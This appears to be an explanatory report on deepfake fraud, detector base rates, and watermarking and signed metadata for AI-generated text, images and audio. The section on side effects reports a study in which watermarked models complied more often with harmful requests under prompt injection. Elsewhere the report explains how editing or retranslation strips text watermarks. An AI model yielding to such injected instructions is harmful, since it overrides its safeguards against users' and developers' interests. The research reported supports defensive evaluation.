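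A live generator must produce each moment of speech almost immediately, often without hearing what comes next. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that needs no later speech and has less built-in delay, not counting computing time, than the 40 to 60 milliseconds typical of many earlier systems. Its developers could use the time saved to improve the sound. Mittal and colleagues also trace some failures to gaps in the training data, such as a lack of high-pitched voices, which developers can fix. A bank that relied on whispering as a test would have to keep checking that it still worked.

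### Ten fakes in 100,000 calls

Because fakes are rare, most alarms are false, as in the example of the accountant's voice messages. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a day, 10 of them fake, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day the detector catches 9.5 fakes and flags about 1,000 genuine callers, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

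If p is the share of calls that are fake, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With p = 0.0001 and a TPR of 95%, the formula gives these results.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Fakes caught per day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
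| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

The lower rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold would also miss more fakes. Many detectors perform worse on real calls than the top row. Xue and colleagues' better detector, with an average equal error rate of 6.8%, would raise about 6,800 false alarms a day and catch nine fakes.

The bank therefore can't hang up on everyone the detector flags. Even a five-minute check on each of 1,000 callers would take 83 hours of staff time a day. It could instead run the detector only on calls where a mistake would be expensive. If 1,000 of the calls ask for a large payment to a new recipient, and 8 of the 10 fakes are among them, the original detector would raise about 7.6 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Ho and colleagues also suggest this, and note that more false alarms may be acceptable when the response is a callback before a large transfer than when it is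 blocking a routine call.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) likewise recommends using detectors to pick out calls that need another check, and advises against making them the main barrier for payments. Banerjee and colleagues' system can log a suspicious call, challenge the caller or drop the line, depending on the score. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) tests software that looks for signs of fraud in what the caller says, which could also catch scammers who use their own voices. This paper too advises against blocking calls automatically.

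A detector's alarm is much more likely to be right when an investigator is checking one suspect recording. Someone already had a reason to suspect it, so the chance that it is fake is far higher than 1 in 10,000. If the other evidence puts that chance at 50%, an alarm from the same detector is right 99% of the time. If it is only 10%, the alarm is still right 91% of the time. These figures assume that the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings of this kind, which is doubtful if the recording comes from a new generator.

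### Hanging up and calling back

In October 2026 Interpol ran a campaign against deepfake scams, and police in Cyprus advised people to end a suspicious call and contact the supposed caller on a number they already trust, according to Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026). This works however good the fake is, in any language and over any line, and it also works against a human impersonator. It takes a few minutes, the real person has to be reachable, and the number must not come from the caller. Fraudsters often demand secrecy and speed, which discourages this check, so a company needs a rule requiring it even when the director seems to be in a hurry.

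Asking a question that only the real person could answer is quicker. A Ferrari executive did this to stop a caller who was imitating the chief executive's voice and southern Italian accent, according to CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025*. But a fraudster may find the answer online. *CallShield* proposes a technical version, a watermark in the caller's voice that proves the call comes from a contact the receiver already trusts. It can't help with a caller who hasn't set it up.

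Ho and colleagues describe a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan who withdrew in 2026 when the employer asked to meet in person, before anyone had analysed the recording. The evidence for such checks comes mostly from incidents like this one. Ho and colleagues propose comparing defences in staged attacks, including a control group with no defence, but they have not run the experiment.

The best-known fraud of this kind began in January 2024, when a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. It asked for a secret transaction, and he suspected phishing, according to SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers*. His doubts went away when he joined a video conference and recognised the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but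 every other participant was fake. Over a week, he sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, the South China Morning Post reported.

The fakes were probably recorded in advance rather than generated live. Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police said so, and added that they did not interact with the victim, according to HKFP (2024). SC Media adds that the employee had to introduce himself and was given instructions before the call ended abruptly. A later Czech article, Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama*, describes colleagues who answered his questions, but the police account is closer to the investigation.

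If the police are right that the call was prerecorded, almost any unscripted question would have exposed the fraud. A deepfake detector might also have flagged the call, if the company had been running one. Even a check after the call could have saved much of the money, because it left in 15 transfers. The employee had accepted the video conference as confirmation of the suspicious message, although the fraudsters controlled both. The fraud came to light when he contacted headquarters directly, about a week after the first message.

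A similar call worked again in 2025, when a finance officer in Singapore sent about US$500,000 after a video meeting with fake executives, according to CIOL. Another attempt failed in November 2026 in the Indian city of Nashik. ETV Bharat's *Nashik Woman Targeted In Deepfake Video Call Scam* (2026) reports that a hospital employee received a video call with her daughter's face and voice, asking for money for tuition fees. Her daughter was at home for the Diwali holidays, and the call ended at once when the woman questioned the caller.

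The account comes from the mother's complaint to the police, and it doesn't establish whether the fake was live, since a fraudster playing a recording would also hang up at the first question. India's government has selected a project on real-time voice deepfake detection for support, according to LatestLY, but the mother needed no software because her daughter was at home. The daughter normally studies in Jalgaon, so on an ordinary day the mother would have had to hang up and call her there.

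## Watermarks in generated text

Text detectors rely on how predictable the wording is, so they sometimes flag people's writing as AI-generated because it uses plain, common phrases. A company can better detect its own language model's output by hiding a statistical signal in the choice of words as the model writes. A detector with the right key can later test a text for that signal, at a false positive rate the company chooses. The signal adds no characters to the text, and readers don't notice it.

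A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each new token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every entry in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Then it adds the token to the text and starts again.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives an example of where a watermark can hide its signal. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. If the model gives them probabilities of, say, 60% and 40%, a random number decides between them. After "Barack", nearly all the probability goes to "Obama", so the random number hardly matters. Researchers call this spread of probabilities entropy, and a watermark of this kind needs it because it works only where the choice of word is open.

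### The green list

The best-known scheme splits the vocabulary into green and red tokens and nudges the model towards the green ones. As Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the software repeats these steps for every token:

1. It feeds the previous token and a key into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
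2. It uses this number to shuffle the vocabulary, then puts a fixed share of it, called γ (gamma), on the green list and the rest on the red list.
3. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token.
4. It turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The lists change at every step, so no word is green throughout a text. With δ = 2, the odds of a green word against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" goes from 40% to 83%. But if "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99%, its probability stays at 93% or higher. The bias has much less effect when only one word is right than when several would do. In a simpler version, the software never picks a red word. This gives a very strong mark but makes "Barack Obama" impossible whenever "Obama" is red.

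The detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists for each token in the text and counts how many tokens are green. A person who has never seen the lists will hit green about as often as luck allows. The detector compares the count with luck like this:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number of those that are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical amount the count varies by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations between G and γT.

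Suppose γ is 0.25 and 45% of the tokens in a text turn out to be green.

| Tokens (T) | Green tokens (G) | Expected by luck (γT) | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 1.94 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 90 | 50 | 6.12 | 6.5 |

About 4% of unmarked 20-token texts, roughly a sentence long, would have nine or more green tokens by chance. For an unmarked text of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, the chance of 90 or more is less than one in a billion. The same bias is stronger evidence in a longer text because z grows with the square root of the length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked when z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A text with 45% green tokens exceeds that threshold at about 75 tokens.

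The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of repeated text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name 30 times collects 30 green tokens from one random assignment, which can trigger a false alarm. Counting each repeated sequence only once fixes this. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that practitioners worry about the same kind of false alarm on repetitive standard code.

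Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. The detector caught 98.4% of them at the threshold of 4. All the misses were in the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, and were typically passages where the model had reproduced memorised text. The test used OPT-1.3B, a small and now old model. More advanced models tend to give one next word a higher probability, which makes their text harder to watermark, so the detection rate is probably lower for current models.

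### Keeping the average unchanged

A green list changes the probabilities of words, so the model writes a little differently than it otherwise would. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed leaving the probabilities alone and changing only the source of the randomness. The software calculates its "random" numbers from the key and the preceding words, and they look random to anyone without the key.

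In Aaronson's design, each candidate word gets such a number r, between 0 and 1. If p is the word's probability, the software picks the word with the largest value of r^(1/p). Suppose "overcast" (60%) gets 0.5 and "grey" (40%) gets 0.8. The values are about 0.32 and 0.57, so the software picks "grey". Over many contexts it still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, matching the word's probability. The detector recalculates r for every word in a text, and in marked text the numbers tend to be closer to 1 than chance would predict. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson explains that users shouldn't notice the watermark because a typical answer is one of an enormous number of about equally good ones, and the software can steer among them.

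This kind of watermark reduces the variety of a model's answers. The same key and preceding words always give the same numbers, so a model asked the same question twice may give the same answer twice.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also draws on the model's own probabilities, but it picks the word by a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) published the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. For each new token, the software does the following:

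1. It hashes the last four tokens together with the key.
2. From the result it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws contestants from the model's probabilities. Three rounds need eight contestants, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the contestants at random. In each pair the token with the higher score goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
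5. It repeats this with the next round's scores until one token is left, which becomes the next token in the text.

Most of the team's experiments use 30 rounds. That would mean drawing about a billion contestants per token, so software can calculate the result directly instead.

A tournament with one round and two contestants shows why the average doesn't change. If "overcast" again has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, both contestants are "overcast" 36% of the time, both are "grey" 16% of the time, and there is one of each the other 48%. The keyed scores can take four forms, all equally likely.

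| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that the model writes "overcast" | Chance that the chosen word has score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Average | | 60% | 62% |

On average the model writes "overcast" exactly as often as before. But 62% of the chosen words have a score of 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key. The detector looks for this excess by averaging the scores over the whole text. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, only 50.5% of the chosen words would have a score of 1, which is almost no signal.

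Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary. The software skips the watermark whenever the same four tokens come up again, to keep a single bias from repeating within an answer. Matches with more than two contestants give a stronger signal but change the average.

The team tested whether users notice the watermark in a live experiment on Google's Gemini chatbot. The system sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, about 20 million responses in all. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02% respectively, slightly in favour of the watermarked model but well within chance. In a smaller experiment, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. The watermark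 slowed a test model by 0.57%.

The live test is strong evidence that the average user is as satisfied as before, but weaker evidence about rare failures, because people seldom rate answers and may not notice a factual error in an answer they like.

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, lets the developer adjust the trade-off between signal and variety by setting how much of the model's unpredictability, or entropy, the watermark may use. The rest stays as ordinary randomness. Xiang Li, who helped write the technical report, calls entropy "a kind of money" in an interview with Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* (2026). *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds that preserving variety in this way weakens the signal and makes the watermark harder to detect.

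### Limits that need no attacker

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, which contain fewer word choices that can carry the mark. Desmarais reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token answers to questions from a Reddit forum and in about 95% of 400-token answers. A three-sentence fraudulent e-mail would usually be much shorter than 200 tokens. The EU's code of practice on marking doesn't require watermarks in texts under 200 tokens.

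A false positive rate of 1% is also far higher than the 3 in 100,000 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind. Each company has its own key, so a university that wanted to catch text from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would need three detectors. If each had a 1% rate and their errors were independent, the university would wrongly flag about 30 of every 1,000 essays that students had written themselves. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, as would letting the detector give no verdict when the score is unclear, a method Dathathri and colleagues describe.

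Predictable text leaves few word choices for a watermark to use, even when the text is long. Only one token is right after "2 + 2 =", and only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Anthropic accepts that its watermark is sparser in factual passages and in code, where it can appear in the comments but barely appears in the working parts. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* (2026) points out that a code formatter may scramble what little signal is there. OpenAI's detection rates are much lower for mathematics and recipes, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* (2026).

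A developer can use a green list only where several words would fit, so that it never forces an odd word into a fixed phrase. The detector then has to know where those places were. *Invisible Entropy*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, notes that earlier methods found them by rerunning the original model, which is slow and may expose the model. Their method does not need to rerun the model.

Editing weakens a watermark more than the number of changed words suggests, because the keyed numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% cut it to 17%. SynthID-Text hashes the last four tokens, so one changed token spoils its own score and the scores of the next four. If an editor replaces a random 10% of the tokens, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the positions keep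 their signal, and at 25% about 24% do. A scheme that hashes only one previous token would keep 81% and 56%, but it would reuse the same keyed numbers more often.

Length can make up for some of this. In the strict version of the green list, if someone unaware of the lists changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text, about 800 tokens would still be green, compared with the 500 expected by chance. That gives a z-score of about 19. Text watermarked in practice starts with a weaker mark, but the mark should survive a light edit much better in a long report than on a single page.

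Text that Claude has only proofread carries almost no watermark. The model mostly copies the draft, and each next word is nearly certain while it copies, so only the few corrections can carry the mark. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark because the model chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Hindi and has Claude translate it therefore hands in marked text, although the argument is their own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices could mark their own drafts as AI text by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. This is right for translation but unlikely for a light clean-up. Translating Claude's text with another program removes the watermark, because the new words come from a system without the key.

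A text's language affects watermark detection less than it affects detectors that guess from style. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages. A watermark detector finds only the mark it has the key for, so, as with the cloned voice message, a negative result doesn't show that a person made the content. People can also deliberately remove or forge marks.

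### Who marks text, and who can check it

Google was already using SynthID-Text to watermark answers in Gemini when Dathathri and colleagues published their paper in October 2024, and they believed it was the first text watermark used at that scale. Google has since released the software as open source. Developers who add it to another model choose their own key and can run their own detector, but that detector can't identify Gemini's text because Gemini's watermark depends on a key that Google holds.

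Anthropic followed in August 2026, when the EU's AI Act began to require machine-readable marks. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, although some early reports, including InfoQ's, described a green list. Models launched since 2 August have carried the mark from the start, in every product and country, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The law covers only the EU, but Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. The company has since extended the mark to many older models, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how random its word choices are.

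Anthropic says its detector can only estimate how likely it is that Claude took part in writing a text, and can't tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. It also says the mark holds no information about the user or the conversation.

In August Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", and the detector is now in a private preview that isn't open to ordinary readers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, those who can apply to use it include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and companies that must verify marks on their own Claude output.

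OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October 2026. It is on by default for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. Developers elsewhere can switch it on for selected models, and OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026). Most ChatGPT text written outside the EU therefore has no watermark, unlike Claude's text.

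Only approved researchers and expert organisations can run the detector, partly because, according to OpenAI, it is unreliable on short and edited text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The public checker that OpenAI describes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) handles images and audio but not text.

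In OpenAI's own tests, textGrain matched or outperformed SynthID-Text. Two outside groups, at Cornell University and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, had only just received access when Desmarais spoke to them in November and had not begun testing. Thomas Souverain, an AI ethics researcher in Paris, told her the method seems reliable but it is too early to say whether it meets the EU's requirements, which set no measurable threshold. The European Commission (2026) named five criteria for text marks in a study published in May: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. Accessibility means how easily people can check a text and understand the result. The study found existing techniques promising, but restricted detectors do poorly on accessibility, and a separate detector for each company does poorly on interoperability.

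Without a key, it is hard even to confirm that a company marks its text. In September, Desyatirikov (2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*) tried to do this for Claude with a published test, which has the model repeat a string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as four fruits. Because the keyed scores depend on the preceding tokens, a watermark should make the preferred fruit change with the digits. The test detected SynthID-Text on a small open model, but ten versions of the test detected no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

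Desyatirikov showed on the open model how that can happen. If the software treats the digits in the user's request as context it has already used, it skips the watermark at the word the test measures. He then redesigned the test so that the model had to generate the digits itself. On Fable, the probability of the preferred word varied by 0.57 between strings of digits, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked.

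That still didn't settle the question, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, some strings more often than others, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model without any watermark also showed a swing of 0.59. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had marked the other two Claude models, when one of them began to show a swing like Fable's without refusing any requests. An outsider who sent thousands of requests could therefore conclude only that the mark is probably there.

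### Side effects on what the model does

In September 2026 Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, reported that a watermark can change how a model follows its safeguards. For the company's *The Provenance Tax*, the researcher Andrea Siposova compared models running with and without SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary setting. She tested six models with downloadable weights, which did not include Claude, using a widely available open-source version of the watermark, according to Playtech.ro's *Un watermark AI poate schimba comportamentul modelelor*.

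One part of the study measured whether the models refused harmful requests. The watermark made little difference when the request was plainly harmful, but it had a larger effect under prompt injection, where an attacker adds instructions meant to make the model ignore its rules. Some models that had refused without the watermark complied when it was added, and attacks succeeded more often, according to Computertrends' *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*.

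The other part measured tool calls, in which a model picks a program to run and fills in the details, for instance to open a file. Computertrends counted a drop in accuracy on six of seven models, while Lasso's summary gives five. None of the drops was dramatic. Some calls that had worked now failed and others began to work, so the overall score could understate how many results changed. On some models, the watermark changed more results than a change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choices are. This comparison is useful because any rerun with new random numbers changes some answers.

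A scheme that leaves the average unchanged can still do this because the average runs over all possible keys, and a company uses one key or a few. In the one-round tournament above, "overcast" has a 60% chance on average, but in a given context its chance may be 84% with one key and 36% with another. If the choice were between a refusal and a harmful answer instead of "overcast" and "grey", one key would make the refusal more likely every time it followed the same words, and another would make it less likely. This fits Lasso's finding that the effect depends on the model and the key. It also fits the difference between the two kinds of request, because a watermark can change little when the model is nearly certain to refuse.

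By the same reasoning, some keys should strengthen a model's refusals. Siposova tested only six models, so part of the rise in successful attacks may come from the particular keys used. Still, Desyatirikov cites an earlier study by Verma and colleagues in which watermarks also shifted models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend, in different directions for different models.

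*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) reports that watermarks of the kind companies use can also cause a model to make factual errors, especially with strong watermarks and long texts. A single poorly chosen word can lead the rest of an answer away from the evidence. The paper's fixes reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Neither this paper nor Lasso concludes that companies should give up watermarking.

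Developers can check for these effects by repeating their safety tests with the watermark on, using the key they plan to deploy. Anthropic writes that its internal tests found no impact on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but this list doesn't include refusals or tool calls. Outside researchers can't easily test those themselves, because they would need the same model without its watermark for comparison, and only the company has that.

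## Watermarks and signed metadata in images, audio and video

A watermark in a 200-token text can use at most 200 word choices. A small picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, and software can change nearly all of them slightly without anyone noticing. Watermarks in pictures, sound and video can therefore survive much more alteration than watermarks in text. These files can also carry signed metadata.

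### Marking the finished picture or the starting noise

One way to watermark an image is to train two neural networks together. The encoder changes a finished picture very slightly, and the decoder learns to recognise pictures that the encoder has changed. Google's SynthID-Image works this way. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *SynthID-Image*:

1. The encoder takes a picture and returns a copy with small changes to its pixels.
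2. Software damages the copy at random, for instance by cropping, compressing or rotating it, and does the same to an unmarked picture.
3. The decoder gives each damaged picture a score for how likely it is to carry the mark.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, but only within a limit on how different the marked copy may look.

In symbols, the training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that

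minimise the errors of g(τ(f(x))) and g(τ(x)), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

x is the original picture and τ (tau) is the random damage. The function d measures how different two pictures look, and ε (epsilon) is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark easier to detect but also more visible.

A generator can instead add the watermark before the picture exists. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture matching the prompt remains. Gaussian Shading, a method from 2024, uses a secret key to decide whether each number in the starting noise is positive or negative. The size of each number stays random, so the noise looks ordinary to anyone without the key, and the model turns it into a picture as usual.

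To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise, then counts how many of the noise values have signs that match the key. Suppose it compares 1,000 values and 700 match. About 500 would match by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 700 is more than 12 standard deviations above chance. Detectors for text watermarks count green tokens in the same way.

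Gowal and colleagues accept that marking the noise can leave picture quality unchanged, while marking a finished picture always lowers it slightly. But marking the noise can reduce variety, as with text, because pictures that start from similar noise tend to look alike. The detector also needs the generator and has to run it backwards, which is slow. Google wanted one detector for all its present and future generators, so it marks finished pictures.

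### What SynthID-Image trades off

Developers want a watermark to be invisible, survive editing, hold a long message, and be quick to add and check. Improving one of these properties usually makes another worse.

Google's team judged the watermark's visibility mostly by eye, because automatic measures of picture quality missed obvious flaws. During development, team members viewed marked and unmarked versions of an image side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Outside raters then looked for flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without the mark. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to other companies, added fewer visible flaws than seven published methods. Logos, sparse drawings and nearly uniform pictures are the hardest to mark invisibly, and a developer can choose to leave them unmarked.

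To measure robustness, the team marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common edits, such as rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. The table shows the share of marked photographs each detector identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | All edits, random strength | All edits, full strength | Spatial edits only, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.97% |
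| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 51.7% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.6% | 15.6% |

StegaStamp detected every watermarked image after added noise but few after spatial edits, and it left the most visible flaws. SynthID-O's detection rate was lowest, at 98%, after several full-strength edits combined.

Google ran this test on its own product and used each rival's default settings. None of the edits was a deliberate attempt to remove the mark, which would be a much harder test. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would be too high for a large platform, because it would wrongly flag 100,000 of every 100 million unmarked uploads.

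SynthID-O can also hide a 136-bit message, for instance to identify the generator or the customer. Reading the message is harder than detecting the watermark. After edits at full strength, the decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly on average, but if the errors were independent, it would get all 136 bits right in only about 7% of pictures (0.9807¹³⁶). The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged pictures. Developers can also make the message more likely to survive by shortening and repeating it.

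Speed matters most for the detector, because Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to check far more pictures than generators make. A higher working resolution would have hidden the watermark better, but the need for speed limited the resolution the team could use.

Google puts its watermark in the pixels of a video and in the frequency components of an audio recording. Software can add most of the mark while the generator is still producing the clip, but it can mark a still image only after the image is finished. Google's detector reports which segments of a video or recording carry the mark, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. This helps when someone has inserted a synthetic sentence into a genuine speech. OpenAI warns that its checker may find nothing if an audio clip is too short or heavily modified, so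 a voice message of a few seconds is hard to check.

### Signed metadata step by step

A watermark holds little information, while signed metadata can include the date, the tool that made the file and a list of edits. The main format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and other organisations founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Companies call metadata in this format Content Credentials.

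Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the format. The process, as C2PA explains it, runs like this:

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, such as when and with what device someone took it. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls these statements assertions.
2. It runs the picture through a hash function and adds the result, which would be completely different if even one pixel changed, to the statements.
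3. It signs the statements with a private key that only the camera holds. The statements and the signature together are called the manifest, and the camera stores it in the picture file.
4. Anyone who receives the file can open it in a checking program. The program recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then uses the matching public key to check the signature.
5. The program looks up the signer's certificate, a digital document that links the public key to an organisation. If the certificate traces back to an issuer on a trust list, the program shows the signer as trusted. Secure websites use certificates of the same kind.

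If the photographer then crops the picture in an editing program that supports the format, the program writes and signs a new manifest. This manifest lists the crop as an action and includes the camera's manifest as the record of an "ingredient". A composite made from several pictures has several ingredients, so its history branches. A later checker can't verify the ingredients because the file no longer contains the original pictures. It relies on the editing program, which checked each ingredient when adding it and recorded the result.

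A valid manifest proves that a particular signer made the statements in it and that nobody has changed the picture or the statements since. The signer is usually a company or a device. C2PA's core specification deliberately leaves out people's identities, though extensions can add them.

The manifest doesn't prove that the scene is genuine. A signing camera would produce valid credentials for footage of a staged accident or of a screen showing a deepfake. C2PA states that its credentials do not indicate whether the recorded information is true. The signature identifies the party viewers are trusting, which is useful if that party is a news agency they know and much less useful if it is a company they have never heard of.

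Missing credentials are even harder to interpret. Adding them is optional, so C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without them.

### Matching against a stored record

Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. When a generator makes an image, the company computes a short list of numbers that describes it and stores the list in a database. To check a suspicious picture, software computes its list and looks for a close match in the database. Unlike a hash, the list changes only a little when someone compresses or crops the picture, so the copy still matches.

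The method works only for pictures in the database, which is expensive to keep. False matches also become more common as the database grows. If an unrelated photo has a one in a billion chance of matching any given record, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% with 100 million records and about 63% with a billion. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest that companies keep records only for a limited time.

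Fingerprints are more useful when combined with the other methods. C2PA lets a company keep a copy of the manifest online and find it through a fingerprint or watermark if the file has lost its own copy. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint, which would make the watermark harder to fake.

### Four difficult pictures

The table shows what a checker could expect to find in four common situations. In the first two, the image is AI-generated and its maker used all three methods.

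| Picture | Watermark | Signed metadata | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the image | Usually survives | Lost | Usually matches |
| Copy re-uploaded to a site that strips metadata | Usually survives | Lost from the file, but sometimes recoverable online | Usually matches |
| Genuine photo lightly edited with AI | Present if the AI tool adds one, but doesn't show how much is synthetic | Shows the original and the edit if both tools sign | Matches the edited version if the AI company stored it |
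| Image from a freely downloadable model with no marking | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A screenshot is a new file, so it loses the original's metadata but keeps any watermark in the pixels. Re-uploading a picture has much the same effect because most sites compress it and discard its metadata. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded the copies that the platforms allowed them to. Most of the original signals were gone, but the ones that Google's and OpenAI's checkers read had survived. Both checkers read SynthID, so the surviving signal was presumably the watermark.

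Metadata is most useful for edited photos. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a dustbin from the edge of a genuine picture, the tool may add the same watermark it adds to wholly synthetic images. Google's detector then reports that the file was probably generated or edited by AI, which a hurried reader may take to mean "fake". OpenAI reports only that a file was "processed by" its tools. A signed history can be much clearer. In a demonstration in May, Gemini reported that a picture was taken with a Pixel phone and later edited with generative AI, according to Beebom (2026). If the photographer kept the original, comparing the two versions would also show what had changed.

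None of these methods helps when a model doesn't mark its output, so only content-based detectors are left, as with an unmarked voice clone. Cameras that sign their photos help indirectly, because photographers can then prove that a genuine picture came from a camera. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that platforms should concentrate on verifying genuine pictures instead of trying to detect synthetic content, according to *Dream machine* (2026).

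OpenAI gives the other cases as its reason for combining watermarks and metadata. The metadata holds the details, and the watermark remains when the metadata is lost. But the two can also seem to conflict. Suppose someone edits a photo with an AI tool, takes a screenshot, and opens it in an editing program that signs only its own changes. The new credentials would be valid and wouldn't mention AI, but the picture would still carry an AI watermark. Both signals would be correct, but the credentials would record only part of the picture's history. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that some researchers warn about contradictions between watermarks and metadata.

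### Who marks, who signs and who can check

*AI Watermarking* (2026) found only three companies, Google, Meta and Amazon, using invisible watermarks as of September 2025. Since then, their use has spread mostly through other companies adopting Google's system.

OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it would add SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It has attached C2PA metadata to images since 2024, and in May it became a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product", a status meant to let other platforms recognise and trust its credentials. On 31 July it extended SynthID, but not C2PA metadata, to audio.

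Nvidia uses SynthID for video from its Cosmos models, and the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs announced in May that they would adopt it (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google's SynthID Watermarking Technology*, 2026). By July, Google also listed Apple as a partner (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, 2026). Google's count of marked images and videos rose from 100 billion in May to 180 billion in October (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

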